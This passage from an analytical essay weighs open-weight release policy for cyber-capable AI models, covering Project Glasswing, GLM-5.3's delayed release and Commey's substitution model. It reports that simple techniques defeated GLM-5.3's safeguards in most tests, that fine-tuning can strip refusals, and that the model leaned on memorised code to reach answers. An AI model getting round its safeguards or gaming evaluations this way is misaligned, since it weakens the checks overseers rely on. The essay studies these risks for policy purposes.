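The motive does not make the argument false. Alexander and Bostrom made versions of it before Anthropic existed, and AISI, which warns about irreversible misuse, has no models to sell. Companies with similar interests have also taken different positions. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that declined to sign the letter. OpenAI signed it, but its president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

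Commercial interest matters more when a company supplies the evidence as well as the argument. In October 2026, Anthropic published a report calling GLM-5.3, a competitor's open-weight model, a major cyberattack risk. Readers have good reason to seek independent tests of such claims. In July, the American and British institutes had tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. Kimi K3 never got the target to run any code the attacker chose, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks.

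GLM-5.3 is a harder case for people who think the danger is exaggerated. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as the first open-weight model to match Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that caused alarm in April, when some commentators predicted disaster if criminals got hold of it. More than a month after Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert saw little public evidence of such harm and thought the warnings were on course to be proved wrong. After a wave of serious software flaws in October, he wrote on the 30th that he largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it". The absence of a catastrophe so far counts against the predictions of immediate disaster, but it is much weaker evidence about biological attacks or what people will do with the next model.

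## The case for giving defenders access first and releasing weights with safeguards

Developers can let selected defenders use a model before deciding whether to publish its weights. The defenders can then find and fix flaws the model could exploit before attackers have a comparable one. After this period of early access, developers can publish the weights with safeguards that survive fine-tuning. If no such safeguards exist, they can keep the weights private and continue to offer hosted access. People who favour this plan agree with advocates of openness that defenders need the best tools, and with critics of openness that nobody can recall published weights.

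The head start doesn't help if it ends before defenders finish enough repairs. The safeguards can fail separately, if attackers can easily train them out of the weights. The head start probably matters more in cybersecurity, where defenders can fix the vulnerabilities a model could exploit, and the safeguards more in biology.

### Project Glasswing

In early 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use) better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that organisations responsible for important software would use it first. Eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, got access, as did more than 40 other organisations.

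The partners have only hosted access to the model. They run it over their own code and the open-source programs they depend on, check what it finds and write fixes. Some of the flaws it found had gone unnoticed for decades. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

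Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the project had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic keeps most of the details secret, because describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. It has published more about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, in which the model reported 6,202 vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical. By May, reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, but only 62% were of high or critical severity.

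Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. The programme was only six weeks old, and Anthropic expected many more repairs within the 90 days that researchers usually allow before publishing a flaw. But it admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system. A serious bug took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

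In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier complained about the shortage of repairs and Anthropic's refusal to release details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right about that, attackers may already have had tools as good as the defenders', and the head start was smaller than Anthropic believed. The security company VulnCheck questioned the severity ratings, which Claude itself had assigned. It also pointed out that the longer a finding goes unreported, the more likely it is that someone else has already discovered the flaw.

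### Who gets access

Few of Glasswing's first partners came from outside the software industry. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a second intake in June of about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. They had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and each maintained code that could have catastrophic effects if successfully attacked. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

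A hospital with two technicians would never qualify by that standard. It still benefits when a partner fixes the operating system its computers run, as long as the technicians install the update, but it gets no help with the booking system a local contractor wrote for it ten years ago.

Even CISA, the US government agency that helps defend American civilian networks, had to wait about two months after the launch for full access to Mythos Preview, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. It still had no clear guidance from the White House when it got access.

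Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced security tools. It can hardly select that many individually, and each new user gives attackers another login they might steal. In October 2026 it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three levels of access, so security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. Members can use Anthropic's most capable models with fewer automatic blocks on security requests. Glasswing's existing partners are moving into the programme.

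OpenAI has a similar initiative, Daybreak, for finding and fixing software flaws. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme vets people who want to use its models for security work. Individuals verify their identity, companies apply on behalf of their teams, and those who pass can use models that refuse fewer security requests. In June OpenAI made one of these models, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Checking identity lets in many more people than Glasswing's selection by importance, but it provides only weak evidence of how someone will use the model.

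All these programmes exclude defenders who are not allowed to send their code or incident records to an American company, as well as anyone the company or its government refuses.

### GLM-5.3 as a test of the plan

In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI gave partners early access to its GLM-5.3 model and then published the weights. It announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened the safeguards. Until then, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that the most sensitive functions would also be open to verified users.

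*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists the organisations that helped Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, test the model, including Tsinghua University and the security firm Qi An Xin. All were Chinese, just as Glasswing's launch partners were all American. The tests found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including some in Windows, macOS and Android. Z.AI also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

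*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia has written risk guidelines with Z.AI, so it is not an independent observer, but the delay still seems to have been a real change in practice.

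It was also very short. If Anthropic's average holds for other software, two weeks is about as long as it takes to write one repair, which users then still have to install. Z.AI's partners had clearly started earlier, since the company announced their results along with the model. But a software maker who first heard of a flaw in the middle of August had little time to respond.

Z.AI said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to downloaded copies, and Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to stay registered while they use the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

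Outside testers published their results in the weeks that followed. On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. On 29 September, Anthropic researchers reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) how often the model could build a working browser exploit, an attack that takes advantage of a flaw in a web browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone with enough hardware could now run a model nearly as good at this task, less than six months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public.

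Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Hosting may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic can put filters around a model it runs itself. These success rates would matter little to an attacker able to fine-tune GLM-5.3, but they matter more for opportunists, who may be able to copy a simple technique without being able to retrain a large model.

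Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but a test by the security research firm Irregular supports Anthropic's account. Irregular tested the officially released weights on 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none of the tasks and completed three at least once. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model, and it resembled what the firm had first seen in GPT-5.2, a closed model released in December 2025.

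Irregular also found a reason to be cautious about some of the scores. In a separate test, its researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, code that GLM-5.3 reconstructed from memory had helped it. A model that remembers the original program can notice what has changed, but it can't do this with a company's private software. Memory may also have raised Z.AI's best-known result, 84.5% on CyberGym, because that score is for finding vulnerabilities that were already known. The browser exploits are probably better evidence of what an attacker could do.

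Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems. Its release also let a small security firm use them without anybody's approval, which Glasswing had not. As for the length of the head start, Anthropic had predicted in early June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. The first of them with downloadable weights took about three months to appear.

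### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Since attackers can remove refusals, some developers try to stop a model from learning dangerous things. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal eliminated about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made.

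What Moonshot removed was useful to defenders as well as attackers, because a security team often has to exploit a flaw to prove that it is serious. An attacker who wants the ability back can fine-tune the model on the missing material, much of which is public. A defender could do the same, but a criminal group that specialises in break-ins probably has more reason to bother than a hospital does.

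The model kept most of its hacking ability, which is not surprising. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at finding and exploiting flaws to its general strength in coding and reasoning. Z.AI reports that the cyber ability of its own model, *GLM-5.3*, "developed faster than we expected" as the company did more post-training. Some of that gain was deliberate, since Z.AI had the model practise security tasks. But if much of the skill comes from being good at programming, a developer could remove it only by making the model a worse programmer, and few defenders would want to use that model.

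Filtering looks more promising in biology, where more of the danger lies in specific knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of technical terms to find suspect documents and, in some versions, a small AI classifier to check them. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects and did about as well as the others on unrelated ones.

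The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats, but the models still resisted learning it. Safeguards added after pre-training had taken less than a tenth as much effort to undo. AISI estimated that a few minutes were enough to undo earlier safeguards, so this resistance is unusual.

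But a filtered model can still reason about dangerous information that an attacker supplies by pasting in a scientific paper or connecting the model to a search engine. Filtering therefore offers little protection against people who already have the right documents and need help understanding them. The models in the experiment were also tiny by current standards. A model with a trillion weights might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

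Data filtering withholds the same knowledge from vaccine researchers as from would-be attackers, but a developer could offer the researchers hosted access to an unfiltered model. There are relatively few of them, and they mostly work at known institutions. The developer could not easily do the same for everyone who writes or maintains software, so data filtering and vetted access work much better together in biology than in cybersecurity.

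### Making safeguards hard to remove

Tamper-resistant training leaves the knowledge in the model but is meant to make the safeguards hard to remove. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, sees how the weights change, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would make less progress. The developer also trains the model on ordinary tasks to keep it useful. Ideally, removing the safeguards would then take so much data and computing power that finding another model would be easier.

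So far the results have been disappointing. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues reported that a method of this kind withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to an attack could defeat defences that had seemed durable in their inventors' tests. A defender has to anticipate every way of fine-tuning the model, because an attacker can keep trying until one works. In July 2026, NIST, the agency that includes CAISI, found that GLM-5.2 might resist manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models, but its test did not cover fine-tuning.

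If tamper resistance did work, it could hurt defenders in a way that filtering does not. A security team that trains a model to stop refusing its requests makes much the same change as a criminal would. If every open-weight model had come with refusals that nobody could remove, Hugging Face might have found no model to help it investigate the break-in it suffered. A developer might avoid this by making only the refusals about biological weapons permanent, but it would need a training method that protects those refusals without protecting the rest.

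### Testing a model as an attacker would use it

A developer whose safeguards can be removed can still test how dangerous its model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger of the two models to be as good as possible at tasks related to biological threats and hacking, and trained it not to refuse requests. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "high" level of risk in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly better than the open-weight models people could already download. OpenAI took these results as a reason to release the models.

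Defenders lose nothing if the model passes this kind of test, because the developer publishes it with all its abilities intact. If the model fails, defenders don't get the weights but can still have hosted access.

But the result depends on how well the testers imitate future attackers, and GLM-5.3 shows how hard that can be. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and later training alone more than doubled the score on tests of exploiting flaws. A tester who had only removed the refusals from GLM-5.2 would have badly underestimated what a well-equipped group could do with it. OpenAI's researchers ran a better test by trying to add skills as well as remove refusals, but they could use only the training methods they knew in 2025.

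OpenAI's comparison with existing models has another weakness. It is reasonable to ask what a release adds to the models already public, but each release raises the baseline for the next. Ten developers could each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, and all ten would pass this test, even if the public started with a harmless model and ended with a very dangerous one.

### Conditions for release

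Tiered release is meant to avoid this by setting the conditions for release in advance. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed, and otherwise restrict access to it. They want the same standards to apply across the industry, because one company can now publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

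Tse and colleagues distinguish "red lines", outcomes that no developer should accept, from "yellow lines", early warnings. They want developers of open-weight models to act on weaker evidence of danger than developers of closed models need to, because access controls can reduce some of the risk from a closed model. They also consider how resilient society is. On that view, a model too dangerous to release in April might be acceptable in December if defenders have used the time to fix most of what it could exploit.

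That is probably the best argument for combining early access with conditional release, because it gives developers a better basis for timing a release than a set number of days. They could check how many of the serious flaws a model found now have repairs, and how many users have installed them. Z.AI, which helped write these guidelines, set a delay of about two weeks for GLM-5.3. In Glasswing's open-source scan, after six weeks maintainers had repaired only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, so a developer who waited for most of the repairs would have to wait much longer.

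If a developer waits that long, a rival may publish something similar first. A Lawfare commentary calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to prepare for everyone being able to run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Supporters of a head start can accept this prediction, because their plan requires only that defenders get access early enough to fix the most important problems before everyone else has it.

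## Whom restriction delays

How much protection a restriction gives depends on whom it delays. A criminal gang may be able to download another developer's model and do as much damage with it as with the restricted one, while a hospital's technicians may have no other way to get a model that good.

### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues propose judging a release by its marginal risk. They define this as how much an open-weight model increases the danger of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already allow. A model that can explain how to pick a lock adds almost no marginal risk, because many websites explain it too.

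*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps that Kapoor and colleagues recommend. A developer worried that its model will help criminals write scam emails would first specify who the criminals are and how they would use the model. Then it would find out how much of this fraud already happens, and how well spam filters and banks' checks stop it. Next it would produce evidence of how much the release would add to the fraud, and work out how hard the increase would be to defend against. Finally, it would state its assumptions and uncertainties.

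Few researchers had done all this by early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed work on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most of it did not clearly assess marginal risk. Researchers who seemed to disagree about the danger had often examined different steps. The paper's example of a low marginal risk, using AI to find software vulnerabilities automatically, is much less convincing now that GLM-5.3 can build browser exploits, but Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models and defences improved.

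*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* applied the idea to a real release by comparing OpenAI's maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with existing models. This kind of comparison measures the marginal risk on the day of release. The risk may be much smaller six months later if someone else has published an equally good model. It also differs between users, because a state hacking unit has more alternatives than a teenager.

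### Waiting for a substitute

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds both differences into a calculation. A developer has trained a capable AI model and must decide whether to publish its weights. If it withholds them, two groups look for a substitute, meaning any other route to a comparable capability. One group is sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and the other is defenders scattered across many organisations. Nobody can predict when a substitute will arrive, so Commey treats its arrival as random, with a chance that stays constant from week to week for anyone still waiting. Substitutes reach adversaries at a rate λ_S and defenders at a rate λ_D, so the average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D.

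In Commey's main example, λ_S is 0.95 per year and λ_D is 0.70 per year, so adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43 years. Commey chose these rates, like all the other inputs, to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data.

The chance that a group is still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). If the developer publishes at once, everyone has the model from the start, so publication makes a difference only where a group would still have been waiting. If the model is worth q to the group, publication adds this much to its expected capability at time t:

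q · e^(−λt)

If the model is equally useful to both groups (q = 1), then after one year publication has added e^(−0.95), or about 0.39, to the adversaries' expected capability and e^(−0.70), or about 0.50, to the defenders'. The defenders have gained more because they were more likely to have had no model without publication.

Commey treats opportunists separately. They cannot train a model or steal one, so their rate is close to zero, and e^0 is 1. Publication gives them nearly the whole capability, however long they would otherwise have waited. Applying the formula at other dates gives the following gains:

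| Time since the decision | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunists with no substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 years | 0.06 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Adversaries and defenders gain almost equally from access in the first month, when hardly anyone has found a substitute. By the third year, nearly everyone has found one, so both groups gain little from access.

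Howard's claim that restrictions mostly burden people who obey them amounts to saying that λ_S is larger than λ_D. Commey proves that whenever this holds, restriction gives adversaries more time with the capability than it gives defenders, even after discounting later access. At the main example's discount rate, adversaries under restriction get about 73% of the access they would get from immediate publication, and defenders get about 67%.

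The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. Commey's counterexample sets λ_S at 0.2 and λ_D at 1.5, so adversaries wait five years on average and defenders wait eight months. After one year, publication adds 0.82 to the adversaries' capability and 0.22 to the defenders'. Something like this could happen if most security teams soon got hosted access to a comparable model while attackers had nobody to copy.

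The result can also reverse if the model is more useful to adversaries than to defenders. With the original rates, adversaries gain more after a year if the model is at least 1.3 times as useful to them. A model that is better at building exploits than at repairing software could easily be that much more useful to adversaries.

Even where defenders gain most, publication may do more harm than good. In the one-year example, adversaries and opportunists together gain 1.39 units of capability and defenders gain 0.50. If a unit did the same harm whether an adversary or an opportunist gained it, each unit defenders gained would have to prevent about 2.8 times that much harm for publication to break even. Any irreversible loss from publishing the weights would raise that requirement. Someone can therefore accept all of Howard's claims about well-resourced attackers and still want to withhold the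 model because of the opportunists.

### The odds of a useful head start

Commey also calculates the chance that early access gives the chosen defenders a useful head start. They deploy protection at a rate μ, and the head start succeeds if they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If the developer waits for a time τ before publishing, the probability of success is:

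μ/(μ+λ_S) · (1−e^(−(μ+λ_S)τ))

The first part is the chance that the defenders would beat the adversaries if the developer never published. The second is the chance that either side finishes before publication.

In Commey's main example, μ is 2.5 per year, so deployment takes nearly five months on average. Project Glasswing began about five months before Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights, and Fasano and colleagues treat that publication as the end of the project's head start. With that μ, a λ_S of 0.95 and a five-month window, the first part is 0.72 and the second is 0.76, which multiply to a probability of about 0.55.

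A longer window would help, but even an unlimited one could not raise the probability above 0.72, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first. A two-week window, the delay Z.AI announced for GLM-5.3, gives a probability of about 0.09. In another of Commey's examples, slow defenders (μ = 0.5) face fast adversaries (λ_S = 4). Their probability of success is 0.11 with a one-year window, and an unlimited window would barely improve it. Such defenders need help deploying protection more than they need a longer window.

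The 0.55 is not an estimate of how well Glasswing worked. The formula describes a single representative deployment, while Glasswing involved many organisations and thousands of flaws. The formula also leaves out failed repairs and partners who leak the model.

### Which release policy does best

Commey compares four policies: hosted or vetted access only, early access for selected defenders followed by release with safeguards, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. Commey scores each policy by its benefits to society, including security, privacy and competition, minus the harm and any irreversible loss. The harm rises disproportionately as attackers get further ahead of defenders.

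In the main example, early access ranks first, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey then repeated the comparison with 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs, including both substitution rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the speed of deployment.

| Policy | Score in the main example | Share of combinations in which it does best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early access for defenders, then release with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
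| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Hosted or vetted access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The best window in the main example lasts 1.72 years, which is longer than adversaries wait on average. It can still be worthwhile because it also delays misuse by opportunists and the irreversible harms of release. But Commey capped the window at two years, and warns against treating a result so close to that limit as a recommendation.

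A policy that does best in 43.6% of the combinations does not have a 43.6% chance of being right, because nobody knows how likely each combination is, and the shares change with the ranges. Hosted or vetted access alone does best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrows the ranges and in 32.3% when Commey widens them, close to the 33.4% for immediate release with safeguards under the wide ranges. An advocate of either policy could choose ranges that favor it.

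The comparison is more useful for showing which disagreements matter. Hosted or vetted access comes out ahead in 25.3% of the combinations in the quarter where adversaries find substitutes most slowly, and in 12.9% in the quarter where they find them fastest. The frequency of opportunistic misuse has a larger effect, since hosted or vetted access comes out ahead in 2.5% of combinations when such misuse is rare and 38.2% when it is common. Assumptions about the wider benefits of openness also matter at least as much as how fast adversaries find substitutes, so two people could agree completely about whom restriction delays and still favour different policies.

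Immediate release with safeguards does well partly because Commey assumes that safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse while making the model only 13% less useful to defenders. Many opportunists leave the safeguards in place, although sophisticated attackers remove them. The 62% figure may be too high for hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. An opportunist who asked for an exploit without stating a malicious purpose would probably have got help.

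### How far behind open-weight models are

Testers have measured the time between the release of a leading closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. The most detailed public tests concern hacking.

In July 2026, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, based on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works. The easiest suited a technical person with little security knowledge, and the hardest required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind.

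The second kind tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. In one simulation, The Last Ones, the model starts with a way into a company network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models. AISI considers this evidence weaker because it comes from only a few simulated networks. Nobody was defending those networks either, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a company that is watching for intruders.

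The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek 28 cents. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ, and an attacker also has to pay people and find a way into the target. Still, at 28 cents a task, a small gang could afford to attempt attacks on many companies, and a small defender could afford to check its own systems more often.

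CAISI reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2 with different tests. It downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, and it tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off. To compare models that had not all been given the same tests, it used the results to calculate an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, such that a model's chance of success is 1/(1+e^(−(θ−δ))). GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

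A few months can make a large difference to what attackers can do. One CAISI test used 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and gave models credit for each stage of an attack they achieved. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Claude Mythos Preview 57%, although Mythos Preview had appeared only two months before GLM-5.2. Attackers limited to GLM-5.2 therefore had a much less capable model for this kind of attack. AISI had warned that it could not predict from its July estimate whether open-weight models would soon match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

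Open-weight models did catch up, roughly on schedule. Barry, of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored as high on the group's index of hacking ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that the index combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. On the browser exploits that Fasano and colleagues tested, GLM-5.3 was nearly level with Mythos Preview, which was less than five months older. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 had done about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's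 weights in November. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

Lyptus Research, another group that tests hacking ability, estimated the gap at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks that take a person 10.5 hours when it could use ten million tokens, but only 3.1-hour tasks when it could use two million. An estimate of the gap therefore depends partly on how many tokens the testers let a model use.

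How far open-weight models lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI found that they had been about four months behind in general ability since January 2026. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was only 95 days behind at launch by Raschka's measure, which also covers general ability. But when NIST ran it on The Last Ones, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A policymaker who looked only at Kimi K3's general scores would have overestimated its hacking ability.

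Public tests may also make the gap look too small, because developers can train for them, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from May 2026, found the gap almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Part of that difference could come from testers using outside companies that run open-weight models badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 itself, and still found it significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on a private programming test, although Z.AI had ranked it above Opus 4.7 on standard coding tests.

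### From a gap to a delay

Putting these measurements directly into Commey's formula would mean assuming that attackers get a substitute after five months on average. λ_S would then be 2.4 per year, compared with 0.95 in the main example, and the chance of a successful five-month head start would fall from 0.55 to 0.44. By the end of a year, publication would have added only 0.09 to the adversaries' expected capability, because most of them would have found a substitute anyway.

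An open-weight release reaches defenders on the same day as attackers. If neither side had any other route, λ_D would also be 2.4, and restriction would delay both groups equally. Opportunists could also download the rival's model, so their rate would no longer be close to zero, and withholding the first model would delay them by months instead of indefinitely. The gap is therefore evidence that a restriction may not last long, but not that attackers escape it sooner than defenders.

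Commey also assumes that attackers find substitutes at a constant rate, which does not fit how public releases arrive. At a constant rate of 2.4 a year, attackers have an 18% chance of finding a substitute in the first month. If they depend on open-weight releases that consistently come four to seven months later, that chance is close to zero. If a substitute were certain to arrive after exactly five months, defenders who deploy at Commey's rate would have a 65% chance of finishing in time, compared with 44% if it could arrive at any moment. Commey acknowledges that the calculation rules out events that give several groups access at once, as an open-weight release does.

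Past gaps have also varied. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. A defender who plans around the average could easily have too little time.

Testers measure the lag between a closed model's public release and the publication of an equivalent. The closed model's developer may have had it for some time before release, and a particular attacker or defender may be unable to use the equivalent once it is published. Kimi K3, for instance, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A small gang or a small hospital doesn't have those chips, but either might rent them or pay a company to host the model. The hospital may need its lawyers' approval first, and may not be allowed to use a Chinese model at all. Delays like these could make λ_D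 smaller than λ_S even when both sides can download the same file. However, a hospital with hosted access to a good closed model might not need a substitute.

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including defenders' and attackers' waiting times, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm newly enabled attackers would do. When developers release a model, they could collect some of this information by recording who gets access and when each recipient first uses it. Attackers' waiting times would be much harder to find out.

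### Distillation and theft

Sophisticated attackers are most likely to get ahead through routes that others cannot use. In Commey's calculation, the rates for separate routes add up. Suppose, for illustration, that λ_S is 0.95, with rivals' releases contributing 0.70, distillation 0.20 and theft 0.05. Stopping all theft would lengthen the adversaries' average wait from 1.05 years to 1.11, and stopping all distillation instead would lengthen it to 1.33. Neither would make much difference while rivals kept publishing, but if rivals stopped, theft and distillation would become the main routes.

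Keeping a model's weights private does not prevent distillation, which requires only a huge number of answers from the hosted model. The developer can, however, look for suspicious accounts and close them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using answers from Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The article suggests distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was good in general but poor at hacking, since Moonshot may have copied mostly answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks.

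If that explanation is right, safeguards on hosted models also keep exploits away from developers who copy those models by training on their outputs, because a model that refuses to build an exploit gives them none to learn from. But the evidence is one model's uneven scores and an accusation from a government that was competing with China. Moonshot also closed much of the gap in hacking within months. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks even though Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data.

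Distillation forces a tradeoff on people who favour hosted access over published weights, because giving more defenders access shortens their wait but also gives copiers more accounts to use. Anthropic limited this risk with Mythos Preview by admitting few organisations, which left many defenders without access. If a copier publishes its model, defenders get a substitute too, but if a state keeps the copy for its own hackers, only λ_S rises.

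Someone who steals a model's weights gets the entire model, including abilities that the hosted version would refuse to use. Weights shared with a limited group can also reach outsiders. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and copies soon circulated online. Kapoor and colleagues cite the case as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce. That leak gave defenders the model too. A state that stole weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so the developer might go on believing that its restriction was working. For the same reason, nobody can estimate the rate of theft from publicly known cases.

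Commey also expects attackers to try harder to find a substitute when the capability is worth more to them, which would raise λ_S for the models that developers most want to protect. Better security at the developer would lower λ_S, and unlike most ways of delaying attackers, it need not take anything away from defenders.

Once a state has stolen a copy of a model's weights, withholding them no longer keeps them from that state. Commey finds that publication with safeguards is then better if its protection for defenders and other benefits outweigh the extra opportunistic misuse and any irreversible loss. Publication might well be better for a model that is mainly good at finding software flaws. But if a model could help a small group start a pandemic, its developer could still have good reason to keep the weights private, because the state that stole them may be much less likely to use them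 that way than somebody who downloads them.

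## How quickly attackers and defenders can use the same capability

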